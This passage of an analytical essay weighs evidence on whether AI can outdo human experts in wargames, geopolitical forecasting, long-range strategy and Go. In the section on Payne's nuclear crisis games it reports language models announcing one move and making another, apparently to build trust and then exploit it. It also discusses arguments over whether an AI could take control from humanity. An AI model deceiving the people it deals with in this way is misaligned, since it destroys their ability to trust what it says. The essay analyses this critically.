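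Whether a model seemed more aggressive than the experts also depended on how the researchers ran the simulation, even in details unrelated to the crisis. They could have the model state a team's decision at once or first write out a discussion among the players. Models chose more aggressively when these discussions were longer, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human level but tended to take GPT-4o past it.

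The models failed most clearly at imitating people. When the researchers described every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath, the team's choices did not change significantly. The simulated players spoke in short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when the instructions emphasised discussion. These failures are good reasons not to use such models as stand-ins for human players, but they are weaker evidence of how well a model would choose if asked for its own advice. All three models are also now well out of date.

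### Newer models in four crises

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six more recent models in four simulations that US universities had used for teaching. The simulations covered the Arctic, the Middle East, the response to an American wildfire, and tensions between the United States, China and Taiwan. The human players were groups of graduate students, not experts. Each group represented a country or an organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action in each round. The models received the same background material and options.

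The table shows how often each model chose the same action as the students. The wildfire simulation had only one round, so there are 63 choices in the first round and 45 in the second.

| Model | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

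Each choice had between three and six options, so a model that picked at random would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time. Four of the models did better than that in the first round, but none was clearly better than random choice in the second.

This does not show that the models' judgment collapsed. Solopova and colleagues stress that agreement does not measure good strategy, and the students may have chosen badly. How often people agree with each other also limits how much agreement to expect from a model. If two groups of students in the same role would agree only half the time, a model that matched one of them 54% of the time would be at least as close to that group as the other students were. As a crisis develops, there may also be more than one reasonable way to continue, which would reduce agreement among people as well as between people and models.

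The models' explanations were mostly about stability, cooperation and reducing risk, with little reasoning about an adversary's aims. Yet every model chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. Someone reading only the explanations might expect more restraint than the models showed. The explanations are also weaker evidence because GPT-4o sorted them into categories and people checked only some of its work.

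### Three models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) measured victory, but only in games between AI models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against itself.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number, with all-out war at 1,000, but showed the models only verbal descriptions. The software occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side that had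 the accident knew it was one.

The table gives wins and losses, without the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | No deadline | With a deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

Claude's overall lead is weak evidence that it was the best strategist, since a player with an even chance in every game would win at least eight out of 12 about 19% of the time. The effect of deadlines on GPT-5.2 is more striking. All six of its wins came in games with a deadline, which would happen only about 3% of the time if the wins had fallen at random among its 12 games. Payne suggests that the model held back until a deadline meant that restraint would lead to defeat. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, and he acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects.

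### Deception and prediction

Payne concludes that the models tried to deceive each other without being instructed to. The best evidence is Claude's behavior, which is consistent with building up trust in order to exploit it. At the bottom of the scale, Claude's actions matched what it had announced 84% of the time. In the middle of the scale, where nuclear weapons come into play, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. In one game, it announced nuclear posturing and then threatened a strategic nuclear attack.

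The game's design makes this less spontaneous than it sounds. A player who has to give an announcement and an action separately, and explain any inconsistency, will naturally consider making them differ. The briefing also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so when Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait", it may have been playing the part it was given. Plausible reasons for a move also don't prove what produced it.

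The models' forecasts of the opponent's action were off by an average of 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. On the same scale, major conventional operations are at 80, nuclear signalling starts at 125 and the use of tactical nuclear weapons starts at 450. Even Claude's lower error doesn't by itself show skill, because an opponent that keeps doing the same thing is easy to predict. To show skill, a model would have to beat a simple rule that always predicts the opponent will repeat its last action.

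Some of the most important forecasts failed because the opponent changed its behaviour. In a game that ended after 12 turns, Claude was far ahead on turn 11. It judged that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening and expected a nuclear demonstration at most. GPT-5.2 made a strategic nuclear threat and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's false alarms might be hiding a real strike, but still forecast only a threat. Both models identified the danger but gave it too little weight, a mistake that good human forecasters try hard to avoid.

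### Escalation and the choice of ends

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and the level of strategic nuclear threats in 76%. The 95% figure may be somewhat too high, because it counts every action from 450 upwards and some of those above 450 are only threats. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases were accidents that occurred after GPT-5.2 had chosen actions at 725 and 950.

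No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Because no people played the game, these rates don't show that AI is more willing than a human leader to use nuclear weapons, or how people would behave in such a crisis. Human players might also use imaginary weapons more freely than real ones, and no crisis between great powers has led to a nuclear attack that could serve as a comparison. Payne hopes that models could eventually play thousands of games to explore how crises develop, but says that researchers must first check where the models reason as people do. Lamparth and colleagues cite Emery's research on early attempts by the US military to replace human players with computer models, which found that the change led to more "rational" play but also to more use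 of nuclear weapons.

Winning one of these games is also doubtful evidence of better judgment. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, while one slowly lost territory. Many people would consider this one of the tournament's best outcomes if the crisis were real, but under the rules one side lost. In another game without a deadline, GPT-5.2 described its aim as winning back territory without actually using nuclear weapons.

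GPT-5.2's defeats may therefore reflect its goals as much as its understanding of the situation. Payne suspects that training to please human raters made the model reluctant to escalate, though he has no access to the details of that training. A wargame can leave players' goals open, so a model that risks nuclear war to gain territory and one that gives up territory to avoid that risk could assess the opponent equally well but pursue different goals.

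### What a fair comparison would need

To compare AI with experts in a refereed wargame, the organizers would have to give both sides the same briefing and the same statement of what the government wants, including how much territory it would give up to avoid a nuclear exchange. They would then have to put all the plans into the same format, so that referees could not tell which came from a model. Several groups of referees would have to judge each plan separately. If the groups' scores for the same plan differed by more than the average scores of experts and models did, the result would be little evidence of which side was better.

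Evaluators should score speed and the number of plans separately. Suppose a model writes 30 plans in a minute, of which 15 would work, while a human team takes an hour to write three, of which two would work. The model has produced far more workable plans, which could be valuable in a fast-moving crisis. But half of its plans would fail, compared with a third of the team's, and someone still has to find the good ones. If an expert needs five minutes to check each plan, checking all 30 would take two and a half hours. Unless the model can reliably rank its plans, its advantage is quantity, and whoever picks a plan still has to supply the judgment.

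Another check would be to change the rules and rerun the game, as the Traveller organisers did in 1982. A plan based on a sound assessment of the opponent should still work after small rule changes. If a model's plans failed when referees treated supplies or casualties slightly differently, while the experts' plans still worked, the model's earlier victories would be evidence about the game and not about war.

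## Arguments that little room is left above the best humans

If the best people already do nearly as well as anyone could, a machine can be faster and cheaper but not much better. Several writers think this is true of forecasting, long-range strategy or war. If they are right, any large advantage AI gains in those fields will come from brute force, not judgment.

### Irreducible error

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case for forecasting in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their argument runs:

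1. World events are partly random, so even a perfect forecaster makes errors. This part of the error is irreducible.
2. Trained people are already close to that limit when they forecast geopolitical events such as elections.
3. So AI can't do much better than trained people at forecasting such events.

By trained people they mean especially teams with simple automated tools. They accept that AI far surpasses people at chess, but attribute this mainly to how slowly people calculate, and think few real-world tasks depend so much on speed. Speed can't fully explain AI's lead even in games, since KataGo surpasses the best human at Go while searching no more positions than a person could examine in about a minute.

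The arithmetic of the Brier score shows what irreducible error does to a comparison. If an event's true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The term *q*(1 − *q*) is the irreducible error, and (*p* − *q*)² is the penalty for misjudging the chance. If the true chance *q* is 70%, someone who forecasts a *p* of 60% has an expected score of 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22, which is less than 5% worse than a perfect forecaster's.

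Such a small difference is hard to detect. The perfect forecaster's score is better by 0.07 when the event happens and worse by 0.13 when it doesn't. The average gain is 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. A test would need about 340 independent questions of this kind to have an even chance of reaching a *t*-statistic of 2. In a contest of 50 such questions, about as many as in the Metaculus Cup, the worse forecaster would come out ahead 22% of the time.

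An advantage that is hard to detect can still be valuable. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and sells for 60 cents, which implies a 60% chance. A buyer who knows that the true chance is 70% makes an average profit of 10 cents per contract, or about 17%. Whether AI could "meaningfully" outperform people therefore depends on what the forecasts are used for.

### How close people are to the limit

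The weak point in the argument is the claim that people are already close to the limit. Good calibration doesn't show it. Suppose a team gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, and 70 of them happen. The team is perfectly calibrated, its average score is 0.21, and all of its error looks irreducible. But a forecaster who had read more, or reasoned better about the same material, might have seen that 50 of the events had a 95% chance and the other 50 a 45% chance. That forecaster's expected score is

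0.5 × (0.95 × 0.05) + 0.5 × (0.45 × 0.55) ≈ 0.15

Nearly a third of the apparently irreducible error was ignorance.

People have underestimated the predictability of events in the past. Superforecasters did much better on questions about world politics than the seasoned experts studied before them, who did little better than chance on the same kind of question. Anyone who had studied only those experts might have concluded that world politics was mostly random.

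Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a trained team with search tools already finds most of the useful information, and that each additional source adds less. The recent tournaments fit this view, since bots read far more than people do but only roughly match professional forecasters. But a program that was steadily improving would also roughly match them as it passed them, so the results so far don't show whether bots are near a limit or will keep improving.

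Astral Codex Ten generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor but admits it has found no decisive refutation of this prediction. In July 2026 it estimated that the best bots were about five points behind the professionals on a Metaculus scale and gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate they would be nearly six points ahead by July 2027. It expects a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two.

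To refute the prediction, an AI would have to beat a team of trained forecasters by more than a margin agreed in advance, on several hundred geopolitical questions that both sides answer at the same time. The team would also need software to correct its calibration, because Narayanan and Kapoor say it is unclear how much allowance to make for miscalibration, a minor human weakness. Without that software, the AI could win just by saying 70% where equally well-informed people say 60%.

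A result like the one in the example would be especially convincing. If the team gave a set of events the same 70% chance and the AI correctly divided them into likely and unlikely ones, no rule for adjusting the team's numbers could have separated them. But this would show that the AI had better judgment only if both sides had the same information. The prediction would gain support if new models kept improving at other tasks for several years but stayed level with the team at forecasting.

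### Chaos and long-range plans

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), make a related argument about strategy. They are mainly concerned with whether an AI could take control from humanity, but their reasoning would apply to running a company or a country:

1. The further ahead anyone looks, the less predictable events become, until the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb.
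2. So a superior ability to process information helps less and less as plans get longer.
3. People can use AI tools for shorter tasks whose results they can check, such as designing a bridge or writing a program.
4. So an AI that made its own long-range plans would have no decisive advantage over people with such tools.

Weather forecasting shows how unpredictability limits the value of better information. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. After *t* days, a starting error *e* has grown to

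*e* × 2^(*t*/2)

Errors in a weather forecast double about every two days, and ten doublings multiply an error by roughly 1,000. Measuring today's weather 1,000 times more precisely would therefore extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Barak and Edelman claim that business and politics become unpredictable in a similar way, though not that they are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.

Barak and Edelman imagine a competition between two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. They expect AI to be much better than people at engineering but to have little or no advantage as chief executive. As evidence, they cite Swedish army entrance exams, on which men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors had scored about 1.2 above. They argue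 that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

The scores are weak evidence because they show who gets these jobs, not how much better a cleverer person would do in them. They are also no evidence about an AI whose abilities lie far outside the human range.

A more basic objection is that a good long-range plan doesn't require a long-range forecast. A chess player who has no idea what the board will look like in 30 moves can still put the rooks on open files. Money, allies and technology are useful in most futures, so a strategist can accumulate them without knowing which one will happen. Small advantages also compound. If one company's decisions make it grow 1% more each quarter than a rival that starts at the same size, it will be about 49% larger after ten years, even if neither company planned beyond the next quarter.

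Barak and Edelman would answer that the rival can also use AI for its short-range decisions, and so lose nothing by keeping a human in charge. They also expect people to be able to check an AI's advice, because verifying a good idea is easier than finding it. Grandmasters have picked up some of AlphaZero's ideas, which gives this some support. People could not check a plan that only an enormous tree of replies can justify, such as some queen sacrifices in chess, but Barak and Edelman doubt that such plans work outside games. A reader pointed out in a comment on their essay that an AI would need to find only one that did.

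### Human-computer chess teams

If people with tools can keep up with AI, a person and a chess program together should do at least as well as the program alone. For a time such teams did better, consistently beating programs playing alone in "advanced chess" tournaments of the 1990s and 2000s, as Barak and Edelman note. The person didn't have to be a chess master. In 2005, two amateurs using several computers won a tournament that included grandmasters with their own computers.

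Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for human-AI teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human partner would now be unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that in such a team "the human can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI". Correspondence chess still lets players consult programs and gives them days to think, but nearly all top-level games now end in draws, so players have little chance to show that they add anything.

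A human partner helps by overruling the program when it is wrong. Suppose a player overrules it ten times and is right six times. If the player's mistakes are as serious as the program's, the team gains from having a human. When the program improves, the same player may be right only one time in ten, and the team would do better without them. Programs still make errors that a person could catch, such as Stockfish's failure to detect Leela's fortress. But Leela's network detected it, so a second program could also do the checking.

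Barak and Edelman count winning a chess game as a short-range goal and would expect people to become unnecessary there, so chess teams don't refute them. These teams do show that people can work successfully with a program for years and then become a burden. The same could happen to a chief executive if AI became better at deciding which market to enter. Barak and Edelman argue that this won't happen, but their argument depends on the claim about unpredictability. Chess can't test that claim, because its rules never change and a game is over within hours.

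### Data and command in war

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, partly because so much of it is classified. Two papers by other writers argue that war is especially resistant to automation. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, apply the economists' distinction between predicting outcomes and deciding what they are worth. Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen, in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, concentrate on how commanders reason. Together the papers support an argument like this:

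1. A program that learns from data needs plenty of reliable examples resembling the decision it faces.
2. War supplies few such examples, because wars are rare and differ greatly, and enemies hide or falsify information.
3. Command also requires choosing aims and forming new hypotheses from incomplete evidence, which a program can't do by generalizing from past cases.
4. So AI may assist commanders but will not take over their judgment.

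Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that AI will make people more important in war, because easier prediction makes good data and clear aims more valuable. Hunter and Bowen go further and argue that more data and computing power cannot make machine learning suitable for command decisions.

Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* warns that an AI system trained only on historical data would tend to repeat a mistake CIA analysts made before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The United States had stopped flying U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, the analysts relied on precedent and wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like that before.

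But the analysts were people, so the example doesn't show that people are better at avoiding it. John McCone, the CIA's director, did suspect that missiles were coming, because he thought the new anti-aircraft batteries in Cuba must be there to protect something important. This is the kind of hypothesis Hunter and Bowen have in mind, and it didn't convince most of the experts around him.

Some of these claims would apply to any AI, while others describe the narrow systems of the time, each trained for a single task.

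| Claim | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Wars are rare and differ greatly | Any learner, including a human commander |
| Enemies hide and falsify information | Any decision-maker, including a human commander |
| Someone has to choose the aims | Any AI that acts on behalf of a government |
| A program needs many examples of the same task | Mainly narrow systems |
| A program can't form new hypotheses | Narrow systems, and doubtful for newer language models |

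Human commanders also have few wars to learn from. They make up for it with history, exercises and general knowledge, and a language model has read a great deal of history. Wargames so far haven't shown whether that reading prepares it for a new war. But the small number of wars is no longer enough to show that AI must do worse than people.

The claim about hypotheses has held up less well. GPT-6 Astra's results in unfamiliar games would be hard to achieve without forming and testing hypotheses, though those games had no enemy planting false clues. Hunter and Bowen could reply that the model is still only recombining patterns from its training, but a hypothesis reached that way might still be as good as a commander's.

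The point about aims is the most durable, because a government can reserve the choice of aims for people no matter how capable its AI becomes. But it doesn't limit how well an AI could pursue the aims it is given, just as one general can be a much better strategist than another who accepts the same government's goals.

### The handicap in Go

People who expect AI to go far beyond human ability often point to Go. Before AlphaGo, players commonly guessed that a top professional would need a handicap of about three stones against a perfect player. Nobody could test the guess, but it implied that centuries of study had brought the best players fairly close to perfection.

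A Go match in July 2026 provides some evidence. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2-1 with a two-stone handicap. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* quotes him as saying beforehand that winning an even game against AI was currently impossible. Opinions differed on a fair handicap. In the Go forum post *Code Name*, xela expected professionals to start with three or four stones in a similar event, based on games from 2024. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts thought even six might be necessary.

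Shin lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. His handicap was worth about 18.5 points at the start, so KataGo made up roughly 14 points in the second game and 7 in the third.

The result doesn't establish that two stones is the right handicap, because a player equal to KataGo at that handicap would win at least two games out of three half the time. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones, and according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, he had never beaten a similarly strong AI in practice with that handicap. He had spent months studying KataGo and noticed that it doesn't take desperate risks when behind, though a strong human giving a handicap might. Handicaps also measure strength only in ordinary play. Pelrine used the ring attack to beat KataGo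 even after giving it nine stones.

The time limits favoured Shin. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours a game, followed by 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't compute during his turns. But Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that KataGo could reportedly examine 26,000 variations in those 20 seconds. At two positions a second, a person would need more than three and a half hours to examine that many. KataGo can surpass the best human with a tiny fraction of that search, so much of the handicap Shin needed may come from the size of the search rather than better judgment.

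### Small errors and large defeats

If the gap is about two stones, the best human loses to KataGo by roughly 18 points a game. In a 250-move game, that is about 0.15 points for each of the human's 125 moves. The professionals who thought they were near the limit may have been nearly right about the average quality of their moves. They would still lose almost every even game, because the small losses add up and Go has no luck to offset them.

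How much room is left above the best humans depends partly on what one measures. Slightly better judgment would make almost no visible difference to a forecast of a single election, but it could make a large difference over a long campaign of daily decisions, provided that the advantages add up and luck doesn't outweigh them. In that case, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about forecasts while AI gained a large lead in long contests of many small decisions.

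KataGo isn't perfect either, so the room above people in Go is larger than the gap between KataGo and Shin. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, Grace found that programs had kept improving for at least 14 years after passing the best humans. The top rating rose from 3529 in 2019 to 3558 in July 2020, and she knew of no particular upper bound. These ratings come from games between programs, so they show that newer programs beat older ones but don't measure how much better each move has become.

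### The case for room above people in strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could far surpass people, makes the case in a parable, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. Mr. Humman places himself in the top tier of his small town's chess club, alongside Mr. Neumann, whom most people in town consider the champion. He reasons that Neumann is only an all-rounder, while he is quite good at one particular opening. Someone who ranks players this way leaves no place for people far better than himself, and would not notice how much room there was above him. The parable shows why experts' confidence that they are near the top is weak evidence that they are, though it isn't evidence that such room exists in strategy.

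A more direct argument is that evolution is very unlikely to have made humans close to the best possible strategists, because natural selection shaped their brains for life in small groups, not for running a wartime economy or planning a campaign across two continents. People have also become much better at strategy through maps, statistics and staff work, with no change in their brains, so earlier generations were not at the limit. An AI could add to these gains by running thousands of copies that share everything they learn, although that would be an advantage of quantity.

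The argument from evolution makes it likely that there is some room above people, but doesn't show how much, or how often it would decide a contest. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* puts AlphaZero's chess rating at about 3500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 rating points, so playing without its queen should reduce AlphaZero's effective strength to about 1500. A grandmaster rated 2500 should then score more than 99% against it. The estimate is crude, because it assumes that losing each pawn's worth of material lowers the rating by the same amount however much is already missing. But a large enough handicap would certainly defeat even a perfect player, and in war the two sides seldom start with equal armies.
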